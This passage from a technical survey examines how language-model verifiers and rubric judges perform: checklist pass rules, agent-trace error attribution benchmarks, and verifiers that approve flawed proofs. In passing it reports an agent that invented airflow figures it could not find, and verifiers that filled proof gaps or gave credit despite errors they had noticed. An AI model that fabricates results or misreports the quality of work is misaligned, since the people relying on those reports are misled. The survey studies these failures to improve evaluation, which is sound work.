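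Pan and colleagues' choice of test items probably exaggerates the gap. They had four models judge each whole checklist in one pass, then kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. Judging a criterion separately can help most in those cases, so the advantage should be smaller on an ordinary checklist. The RuVerBench losses on trajectories do not have this problem.

The added cost of judging each criterion in a separate call depends on the length of the text being judged. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that one call per criterion cost about 1.8 times as much as one call per rubric for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on essays, dialogues and other short texts. A 49,000-token trajectory makes up nearly all the input, so ten separate calls could cost almost ten times as much as one, unless the provider discounts text it has already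 processed.

### Harder cases and newer models

Other tests give much lower scores than RuVerBench, partly because of how their makers chose and labelled the cases. *RubricEval* has 3,486 items in two sets. The easy set contains criteria on which four models disagreed when they judged a whole checklist but agreed when they judged the criterion alone. The hard set contains criteria on which they still disagreed. On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 83.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but its score is not independent because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 supplied the gold labels for this set.

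Human checkers agreed with 85% of the 160 benchmark labels they reviewed. If they were right, even a perfect verifier would lose points on about one label in seven. The hard set is useful for comparing models on disputed cases, but its scores don't estimate how often a model gets an ordinary criterion wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested fast, cheap models from autumn 2026 on two sets of yes/no criteria. These are plain accuracies in percent:

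| Verifier | Chemistry answers by students | Medical chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Jev | 81.0 | 77.1 |

Unlike the language models, Jev is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It did about as well as they did and cost far less. The overall results were similar with more expensive models from the same three vendors.

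The scores are lower than those on RuVerBench, even though these outputs are far shorter than a coding trajectory and most of the models are newer. Model size may explain some of the gap, but the labels and criteria probably explain more. Peng and colleagues removed unclear criteria and resolved disagreements between annotators, whereas the medical labels are majority votes among raters who sometimes disagreed.

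Human raters may also follow unwritten conventions. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this as one explanation for their results on graded scales, where the language models usually gave lower marks than people. On essays by learners of English, 36.3% of the human ratings were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any language model's ratings. Perhaps the human raters forgave small slips that a literal reading of the scale would penalise. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this, and the models may simply be biased against top marks. If unwritten conventions are the cause, the fix is to add them to the criterion, with examples for each level.

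### Accuracy by error type

A single accuracy figure can conceal large differences between types of error. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from operations research. A language model turns a problem described in words, such as which warehouses to open, into a mathematical model that a solver program can optimise. Two verifiers then look for errors. The structure verifier translates the mathematics back into a description and compares it with the original problem. The solution verifier puts the solver's answer into words and checks whether it makes sense. Both verifiers ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

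| Error in | Structure verifier: precision | Structure verifier: sensitivity | Solution verifier: precision | Solution verifier: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 88% | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| Constraints | 75% | 67% | 80% | 79% |
| Objective | 94% | 89% | 97% | 94% |
| Parameters | – | – | 89% | 72% |

The structure verifier missed 11% of errors in the objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise) and 33% of errors in the constraints. One likely reason is that every optimisation model has an objective to check, but a forgotten constraint leaves the verifier nothing to check. In a network of pipes, for instance, as much water must leave each junction as enters it. The problem text may not mention this rule because any engineer would assume it, and a language model that overlooks it when writing the mathematics could overlook it again when checking.

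The solver's answer can make such an omission visible. In one case, the formulation lacked the rule that only open warehouses can supply customers, and in the solution warehouse 5 was closed but delivered 90 units to customer 4. The solution verifier flagged the contradiction and suggested that a constraint was missing. The solution verifier caught 79% of constraint errors, compared with 67% for the structure verifier, but it did much better on errors in variables and the objective. Newer models would presumably raise all these figures, but the comparison supports reporting sensitivity separately for each error type, because an average weighted towards easy errors would make the verifier look more reliable on constraints than it is.

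### Finding the error in an agent's trace

In all these tests, someone has already chosen the criterion. But to debug an agent, a verifier must search a trace (the log of a run) and report which step went wrong and what kind of error it was.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) built an early test of this from 148 traces of agents answering research questions (the GAIA benchmark) or fixing software bugs (SWE-bench). Human annotators marked 841 errors in more than 20 categories. The strictest score, joint accuracy, requires a model to identify both the right step and the right category. In May 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the software traces. Length was one obstacle, since the software traces averaged over 600,000 tokens and several models could not process the whole set. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.70 for detecting agents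 that drifted from their goal, but nearly every model scored zero for detecting failures to retain context or instructions.

A newer model did not solve the problem by itself. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested GPT-5.4 on the same traces in two ways:

| Joint accuracy | Research traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
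| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, mostly one step at a time (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

In the step-by-step version, GPT-5.4 rates each model call and tool call on fixed questions, such as whether the call follows its instructions and whether the reasoning is sound. A separate set of questions covers the whole run. Another model then assigns the reported problems to TRAIL's categories.

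One trace shows why the system needs questions about both single steps and the whole run. An agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video, failed, and invented them. Both sets of questions detected the invented figures, but only the questions about single steps revealed a badly formed tool call. The questions about the whole run revealed poor searching and repeated futile attempts, which are hard to see in any single step.

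The jump in joint accuracy from 1.4% to 63.8% is impressive, but it overstates how complete the diagnosis is. Madvil and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of reported errors that match a human annotation. This is a form of precision, so a system could score 100% by reporting one obvious error per trace and missing the rest. The F1 for error categories, which counts misses, rose by less, from 0.43 to 0.55 on research traces and from 0.50 to 0.70 on software traces. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that builds evaluation software.

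The whole-trace scores may make GPT-5.4 look worse than it is. In TRAIL, 575 of 1,987 steps contain an error, so a randomly chosen step would contain one about 29% of the time. On the software traces, only 7.0% of the steps that GPT-5.4 named contained a marked error. A result so far below chance suggests that some of the misses came from reporting the wrong step identifier from a very long log, rather than from failing to recognise the mistake.

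### The decisive step

In Who&When, another test set from 2025, a model must identify one decisive step in each failed run, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The set covers 126 runs by one team of agents and 58 by another, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the first published results were 25.5% on the first part and 8.8% on the second.

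By October 2026 the best result on the two parts together was 52.7%. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) obtained it in *DeFA* with a method that first maps which steps use the results of which earlier steps. A model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and how later steps used it, and picks the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. Step 12 retrieved a correct table. Step 16 made the decisive error by leaving out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings, and step 19 then gave the answer as five films instead of six.

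The table compares this method with a single reading of the whole trace, both done with GLM-5.2. The last two rows use a sample of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a successor that also covers identifying the type of error.

| Test and method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, single reading | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% | – |
| Who&When, DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% | – |
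| Who&When Pro, single reading | 69.7% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 28.0% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 80.3% | 89.3% | 95.3% | 41.0% |

On the original test, the large gain in exact hits shrinks to three points if answers within three steps of the faulty one also count. By that measure, the single reading was slightly better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 72.8% against 69.0%. The more elaborate method therefore adds little for a programmer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway, but software that rewinds an agent to the faulty step and restarts it needs the exact step.

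Scores differ more between the two test sets than between the methods. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure. In Who&When the errors arose naturally, and annotators had to work out afterwards which one was decisive. The higher scores on Who&When Pro could mean that inserted errors are easier to notice, that their labels are more reliable, or both. Scores can also reflect where errors tend to occur. If the decisive step is often near the start, a method can score well by guessing an early step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports accuracy as a gain over a guess from position alone.

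Identifying an error's type remains harder than locating it. In Who&When Pro, which defines 18 error types, the best system chose the right type in only 41% of runs. A tool that chooses automatic repairs by error type will often apply the wrong repair, even when it has located the error correctly.

### Predicting the verdict without the output

A verdict is supposed to depend on the output. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether verdicts could be predicted from the criterion alone. They had four models answer medical questions from HealthBench, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judged the answers against the physicians' criteria. They then trained a text classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts, given only the criterion, not the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written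 the answers. Chance would be 50%.

This does not show that Qwen ignored the answers, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. If most answers recommend seeing a doctor but few give a correct starting dose, even a perfect verifier's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, which most decent answers do not have. The word "fail" was more common in criteria with a negative verdict, as one would expect if many of them describe faults.

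Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the correlation, so they also kept the criterion fixed and changed the answers. A model wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it. In 493 such pairs, Qwen passed the first and failed the second only 37.7% of the time. Coin tosses would give that result 25% of the time. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. They inspected the test pairs by hand, but some may still have been faulty because another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them.

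The reversal tests are stronger evidence of a problem than the classifier, but they cover only one small, old verifier. Bagaria and colleagues write that the effect "is not a model capacity limitation", but testing a single verifier cannot establish that. On RuVerBench's research reports, Llama-3.1-8B performed close to chance, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B, of similar size, reached 88.1. Repeating the reversals with a current model would show whether the weakness persists. Training the classifier on physicians' verdicts for the same criteria would be a useful control. If it predicted those equally well, its success would mostly reflect which requirements are hard to meet.

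## How checklist content and the pass rule set strictness

A verifier that judges almost every criterion correctly can still reject a large share of good work. If all criteria must pass, a single criterion wrongly marked as failed rejects the whole output, and a longer checklist gives the verifier more chances to make that mistake. Strictness depends on the checklist's criteria and the pass rule, often more than on the model that applies them.

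### The arithmetic of "all must pass"

Suppose a checklist has k criteria, and criterion j wrongly fails a share a_j of correct outputs. If the false alarms are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, then

share of correct outputs passed = (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − a_k).

If an output must pass all ten criteria on a checklist, and each criterion independently fails 5% of correct outputs, only about 60% of correct outputs will pass (0.95^10), even though each criterion looks fine when tested alone. To pass 90% of correct outputs, each criterion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

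A rule that allows one failed criterion also passes outputs with exactly one false alarm. That adds 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9, or 31.5 percentage points, and raises the pass rate from 59.9% to 91.4%.

Allowing one failure also lets more flawed outputs pass. Suppose an output violates one of ten criteria, that criterion detects the flaw 80% of the time, and the other nine each raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If all ten must pass, the output gets through only when the first criterion misses the flaw and the others raise no false alarm, which happens 0.2 × 0.95^9, or 13%, of the time. The checklist therefore catches 87% of such outputs, though about 7 of those percentage points come from unrelated false alarms alone. If one failure is allowed, detecting the flaw is no longer enough to reject the output. Another criterion must also raise a false alarm, so the share caught drops to 31%.

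| Pass rule | Correct outputs passed | Caught, if the flaw violates one criterion | Caught, if it violates two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass | 60% | 87% | 97% |
| One failure allowed | 91% | 31% | 75% |

The strict rule has higher balanced accuracy than the tolerant rule when a flaw violates one criterion (74% against 61%), but lower when it violates two (79% against 83%). The tolerant rule is therefore safest with a checklist that covers every serious flaw with two criteria. Removing overlapping criteria, as is usually advised, makes the tolerant rule riskier.

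False alarms are rarely independent. If the ten criteria never raised a false alarm on the same output, the strict rule would pass only 50% of correct outputs, while the tolerant rule would pass all of them. If the false alarms always coincided, both rules would pass 95%.

In some rubrics, certain criteria are also prerequisites for others, so a plain weighted sum gives false credit (Lv and colleagues, 2026, cited in the survey by Chen and colleagues). For example, a medical answer could state the wrong dose and still earn points for explaining it clearly. An "all must pass" rule avoids this problem because the wrong dose fails the whole answer.

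### The same reports under different checklists

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a verifier's strictness comes from the checklist. They invented 12 cloud-computing environments and wrote an inventory of settings for each. Each inventory contained two planted security problems and several minor points that a report could mention or leave out. In one environment, a folder of payroll files is open to anyone on the internet, and the storage account keeps no log of who reads it. A correct report names both problems, while a flawed one omits a problem, invents one, assigns one to the wrong account or exaggerates what an attacker could do. The main strictness experiments used 24 correct and 48 flawed reports.

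One of the researchers wrote six criteria for each environment. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve, ranked by importance, using only the inventory. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then applied each list in three formats. The table gives the share of correct reports that passed.

| Format | Six hand-written criteria | Twelve generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist, all must pass | 95.8% | 4.2% |
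| The same criteria as one paragraph, one verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each criterion scored 1 to 5, all must reach 4 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Both lists caught every flawed report in every format. Replacing Sonnet with Claude Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 changed little. With the yes/no format, the hand-written criteria passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports across the three models, while the generated criteria passed 0% to 4.2%.

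Correct reports failed the generated criteria because the criteria included things the task did not require. For the payroll environment, these were recommending that the folder be closed to the public and mentioning missing resource locks or gaps in the protection against deletion, and the correct reports did neither.

A longer checklist did not by itself make more correct reports fail. The first two hand-written criteria caught 52.1% of flawed reports, the first four 74.0% and all six 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%. With the generated criteria, only 20.8% of correct reports passed the first four and 2.1% the first eight. The share rose to 4.2% with twelve, a difference of one verdict in 48, since Sonnet graded the 24 reports twice. Extra criteria can't make a failed report pass, but a model sometimes answers the same criterion differently in another run,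 which could explain the rise.

The highest pass rate, 100%, came from a free-form verdict, where the prompt asked only whether the report was a correct findings report. All three models passed every correct report. They also passed most reports that omitted a planted problem (Sonnet 100%, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%). The prompt did not mention completeness. With the same outputs and verifier, changing only the standard in the prompt moved the pass rate from 2% to 100%.

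A checklist can have the same gap if its author fails to foresee an omission. In an extended set of 108 reports, Asgari and colleagues added one more real weakness to each inventory, such as access keys that nobody had changed for 400 days. This left 12 previously correct reports missing something important, and the hand-written criteria caught none of them. A later checklist included an open criterion requiring the report to mention every other real weakness in the inventory. With Sonnet as the verifier, that checklist caught all 12.

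The two lists don't provide a clean comparison of people and models, because the person who wrote the six criteria knew which problems had been planted. Opus had only the inventory and a short description of the task. Since it also had to write exactly twelve criteria, asking for a remedy was a reasonable guess. The experiment does show how much damage a few unsupported requirements can do.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a criterion may require an implementation detail that the task leaves open, which lowers the score of a valid alternative. It also describes four code patches that made the same effective change to a default file permission and no other changes. The verifier gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24, a difference that the criteria alone cannot explain.

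### How much the model matters

All the verifiers in these experiments were Claude models, and they agreed on 97.0% to 98.1% of single answers in a regrading of six checklist versions. Models from different companies can disagree far more often. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on only 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts on individual criteria for research reports. Those criteria were probably harder to judge than "does the report flag that logging is disabled?", so the difference in model family is only one possible reason for the lower agreement. Still, two models that disagree on one criterion in five will often disagree about whether a report meets a whole checklist.

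Graded scales leave more to the model's judgment. Asgari and colleagues also had the three Claude models rate each report from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability, and passed only reports with top marks. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The scale did not define a 5, so each model applied its own threshold.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found similar differences among 12 models from four providers. On Brazilian exam essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, although their scores correlated about equally well with human ones (0.47 to 0.56). Switching versions from the same provider could shift scores by up to 133 points. The same pass mark would therefore be stricter with some models than with others. The claim that the checklist sets strictness is best supported for concrete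 yes/no criteria.

### Human-labelled answers

The cloud reports and their labels were synthetic, so Asgari and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two public datasets. In SummEdits, people labelled summaries of conversations as consistent or inconsistent with the source. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported statements in AI-written answers and news summaries. Opus wrote ten general criteria for each dataset, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten.

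| Prompt | SummEdits: correct passed | SummEdits: flawed caught | RAGTruth: correct passed | RAGTruth: flawed caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Three criteria | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Six criteria | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| Ten criteria | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On SummEdits, each step from the free-form verdict to a checklist of ten criteria led the grader to pass fewer correct summaries and catch more flawed ones. Over the full range, the share of correct summaries that passed fell by 14.4 points, while the share of flawed summaries caught rose by 7.6 points. On RAGTruth, the grader did about as well overall with three criteria as with the free-form verdict. Using ten criteria halved the share of faithful responses that passed and raised the share of flawed responses caught by only seven points.

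One question in RAGTruth is why Oracle has two chief executives. The retrieved passages report that its founder, Larry Ellison, stepped down and that two people took over the post. Human annotators accepted the answer that Oracle has two chief executives because Ellison stepped down, but it failed two criteria, one against inferences that go beyond the source and one against unsupported answers. Of the 40 faithful answers to questions, 21 failed the criterion against inferences in one run and 22 in another. The criterion allowed almost no inference, although answering a question from several passages usually takes some.

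In these results, the criteria's false alarms often fell on the same answers. Three of the criteria wrongly failed about 54%, 40% and 31% of the faithful answers. If those errors were independent, only 19% of the faithful answers would pass all three, but 33.8% passed all ten.

For the cloud reports, Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the pass rates for the individual criteria predicted the observed rate of passing all of them to within two points. This is weak evidence that the criteria are independent, because each environment had only three correct reports. If all three fail one criterion, the product and the observed rate are both zero, regardless of the results on the other criteria.

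RAGTruth was also the only dataset where the format mattered. When Sonnet read the same ten criteria as a paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of faithful responses. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the pass rule, since a model that weighs the criteria together does not fail a good answer over one borderline inference. The paragraph format made no such difference on the cloud reports, where the generated criteria required items that were plainly absent, so few judgments were borderline.

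### Changing the pass rule

The pass rule can affect strictness more than the wording of the criteria. Opus had also written a draft checklist for the cloud reports, with four to ten criteria per environment. When a report had to meet every criterion, only 2 of the 36 correct reports in the extended set passed (5.6%). Allowing one "no" raised this to 25 (69.4%) without any change to the answers, so 23 reports had failed on exactly one criterion. After a model reworded the criteria in three rounds, the pass rate under the all-criteria rule was still 5.6%.

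The higher pass rate from forgiving one failure is useful only if the checklist still catches the flaws, and a checklist with good criteria may stop catching them. In the payroll environment, the six hand-written criteria pass all three correct reports and catch five of the six flawed ones when all must pass. The published answers show that four of those five fail just one criterion each, so forgiving one failure would let four more flawed reports through without passing any more correct ones. For the draft checklist, deleting the requirements that weren't in the task would be a better repair than forgiving one failure of any kind.

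Current benchmarks differ in their pass rules. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants on everyday tasks and requires them to meet every criterion. One task asks for a restaurant that suits everyone at a dinner and for the names of the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing. The assistants chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but met all nine criteria in only 152. Another 331 attempts failed solely because they did not name the required files, and they got the same grade as a recommendation of a closed restaurant.

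The user had asked for those files, so the failures are real, unlike the false alarms in the cloud reports. But the pass rate of 28.6% is a poor measure of success at finding a restaurant. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and the much weaker GPT-6 Luna's rose from 18.8% to 38.4%.

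A strict rule also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. When people rechecked 17 of the safety failures that GPT-6.1 Sol had reported in ShellBench, they confirmed only 10. The sample is small, but any of the other seven verdicts could have failed an otherwise good attempt. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of spreadsheet work, counts only attempts with full marks, so one wrongly applied criterion fails the whole attempt. It gives its verifier written instructions for compound criteria and for conditions that were not met.

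In *EverydayBench* (2026), an attempt passes if its weighted average score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. The component minimum has little effect. Removing it raises the pass rate from 31.72% to 32.06%, a difference of five runs, and raising it to 4 lowers the rate to 28.78%. Few attempts can average 85% with a very weak component. A minimum would matter more with a lower threshold, such as the 70% that let the bus summary pass with its invented statistic.

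*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that averaging criteria with equal weights treats them as equally reliable, although a model can judge a length limit far more dependably than tone. Giving uncertain answers less weight reduces noise in the score, but an important criterion such as safety should not lose influence just because it is hard to judge. It would be better to send uncertain cases to a person.

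### Why accuracy hides strictness

Researchers often test a verifier by planting errors in good outputs, which produces a test set with far more flawed outputs than correct ones. Accuracy on such a set can look excellent even if the checklist is useless. If x is the share of flawed outputs, then

accuracy = sensitivity × x + specificity × (1 − x).

The draft checklist caught 98.6% of flawed cloud reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. The hand-written criteria passed 97.2% of correct reports but caught only 83.3% of flawed ones, because they missed the unforeseen omissions. The table uses these rates to calculate accuracy for three test sets.

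| Share of flawed outputs | Draft checklist | Hand-written criteria | Failing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| 90% | 89% | 85% | 90% |

On a set where 90% of the reports are flawed, the draft appears better than the hand-written list, and a program that rejects every report without reading it scores higher than both. A developer who used such a set to choose between the checklists would pick the one that rejects nearly all good work. Asgari and colleagues therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately. Balanced accuracy also reveals the problem, because it equals the accuracy in the 50% row whatever share of the reports is actually flawed.

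### Which criterion is responsible

When a checklist is too strict, counting how often outputs fail each criterion is a misleading way to find the criteria at fault, because one output may fail several. Asgari and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. They treat the criteria as the players and a failed output as the result.

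When criteria are added to an empty checklist in random order, the output passes until the first criterion with a "no" answer is added. That criterion gets the credit for the failure. If n criteria have "no" answers, each is equally likely to be the first of them added, so each gets 1/n of the credit on average. Criteria with "yes" answers get none. These shares are the exact Shapley values for the "all must pass" rule, and calculating them requires only the answers the verifier has already given.

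Asgari and colleagues illustrate it with four criteria and five outputs:

| Output | True status | Criteria that answer "no" | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Flawed | A | A: 1 |
| R2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B: 1/2 |
| R3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D: 1/3 |
| R4 | Correct | D | D: 1 |
| R5 | Correct | None | – |

A criterion's catch credit is the sum of its shares from flawed outputs, and its false-alarm blame is the sum of its shares from correct outputs. A criterion has a unique catch when it is the only one that fails a flawed output, because the output would pass without that criterion.

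| Criterion | Catch credit | False-alarm blame | Unique catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 | 0 | 1 (R1) |
| B | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to three, the number of flawed outputs caught, and the blame adds up to one, the number of correct outputs failed. Deleting A would let R1 through, so A has to stay. Deleting D would let the correct output R4 pass, and R3 would still be caught because B and C also fail it. Deleting either B or C alone would change no verdict, but deleting both would leave only D to catch R3, so a developer should recalculate the shares after every deletion.

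The 92 criteria in the draft checklist for the cloud reports together caused 34 correct reports to fail, while the 72 hand-written criteria together caused one to fail. Asgari and colleagues also used these measures to track what changes when a model revises its own checklist.

A low credit doesn't prove that a criterion is unnecessary. In the payroll environment, one hand-written criterion requires a report to include the open payroll folder, the most serious problem there. That criterion gets a credit of only 0.25 and has no unique catch, because none of the nine test reports leaves the problem out completely, and the one that puts it on the wrong account also fails three other criteria. A developer who deleted every criterion without a unique catch would remove this one. The credits depend on the labelled examples, and nine reports per environment cover few of the ways a report can go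 wrong.

### When the model combines the criteria itself

Some prompts have the verifier score each criterion and then give an overall verdict, with no rule for combining the scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such verdicts follow the model's own scores. The verifiers compared pairs of chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then chose the better answer. Feuer and colleagues fitted formulas to predict the verdict from the five scores. The table gives the share of variation in the verdicts that the better formula left unexplained.

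| Verifier | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate how far the verdicts depart from the rubric. The prompt told the verifier to consider how much each criterion should count for the task. If correctness matters most for a tax question and style for a poem, one formula for all questions will fit badly even when each verdict is sensible. Also, in 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's judgments, depending on the setup, software failed to extract a usable score and recorded a tie instead. The study does show that nobody could reconstruct these verdicts from the scores, so the scores explained them poorly.

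The five scores were also barely independent. In one setup, the rankings for most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, as if a general impression had influenced them all. Sunkavalli found that scoring each aspect of an essay in a separate model call halved this effect.

Newer models follow a stated rule for combining criteria almost perfectly when reasoning is switched on. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of comparing two answers on five criteria, so the models only had to combine them. Under the rule, an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the model has to declare the comparison undecided. Six open models with reasoning switched off or absent named a winner in 9% to 81% of these conflicts. Whenever they preferred the same answer in both orders of presentation,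 it was the one ahead on more criteria, although the prompt had forbidden majority voting. Three open models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments.

When the prompt doesn't state a rule, a strong model applies its own. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 200 pairs of short answers with conflicting strengths, each in both orders. It never named a winner when the prompt contained the rule, but without the rule it named one in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it had made. The two prompts also specified different output formats, which may explain part of the difference.

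The remedy is to state the rule in the prompt, or to have the model judge only the individual criteria and let a program combine its answers. Neither remedy corrects a wrong answer on a criterion. Pan, Xia and colleagues also used 23 pairs of chatbot answers in which, according to all four human raters, each answer was better in some respect. Even with the rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. It applied the rule correctly every time, but its criterion scores differed from the raters', so a program combining those scores would have reached the same verdicts.

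## Missed errors and false alarms in checking mathematical proofs

A proof fails if one essential step is false, however good the rest is, whereas developers choose the standard for passing a summary or a security report. Experts have graded several thousand AI-written proofs by hand, often marking where the argument fails, so researchers can compare a verifier's reasoning with an expert's and see how the verifier reached a wrong verdict.

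### How a flawed proof gets approved

Naik and colleagues read flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had approved. In some cases the verifier repeated the proof's mistake, such as an invalid combination of inequalities, and accepted it. In other cases it filled gaps in the proof without reporting them. For one proof with an incomplete case analysis, it made up the missing justification. To take an invented example, suppose a proof that n² + n is always even considers only even n. A verifier might fill the gap by reasoning that n + 1 is even when n is odd. That reasoning is correct, but the proof doesn't include it, so the verifier would be wrong to accept the proof as complete.

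Verifiers also accept false claims on trust. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a pass mark of 0.9. Seven models graded the same proofs. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some solutions "proved" it by claiming that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, although they are a textbook example of a ring that is not one. The experts gave these solutions zero, while nearly all the models gave them 0.9.

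Sometimes a model identifies an error and gives credit anyway. Another problem required a function that belongs to the space L^p but to no other L^q (roughly, its pth power has a finite integral and no other power does). The submitted function did not meet this requirement for exponents below p. GPT-5.2 Pro explained this correctly but still awarded 0.5. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message from a failed run.

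These examples are weaker evidence than they look, partly because a score of 0.5 still fails the proof. The software also asked for the score before asking for an explanation in a second prompt, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have found the error only after giving the score. In other runs, the models could write an analysis before or after deciding. Gonzalez and colleagues report that these analyses also frequently identified substantial flaws in proofs that then passed or scored too well, but they give no count. A simple precaution is to have the model classify each error, for instance as a critical error or a justification gap, and have a program fail any proof with a critical error.

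### How often it happens

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues published error rates for eleven model configurations on their 888 proofs. The table shows six of these configurations, with error rates based only on the verdict, not the reasons.

| Verifier | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
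| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

No model did well on both missed errors and false alarms. Both rates would probably be lower on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues dropped the easy proofs and kept plausible ones on which repeated runs of a smaller verifier gave different verdicts.

Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 had errors of reasoning and another 25 had structural errors, such as a missing case. Of the 74, 51 asserted a nontrivial claim without adequate support. One proof in the collection is meant to show that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It includes an argument that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but no proof that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would make 1 the largest positive whole number, since squaring any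 other gives a larger one. A verifier can easily overlook a missing premise like this if it checks only whether each line follows from the one before.

Models that write better proofs also catch more errors in other proofs. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.78 across eleven configurations. But the better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs (proving ability had a correlation of −0.49 with the share of valid proofs accepted), so it was a weak predictor of overall accuracy as a verifier.

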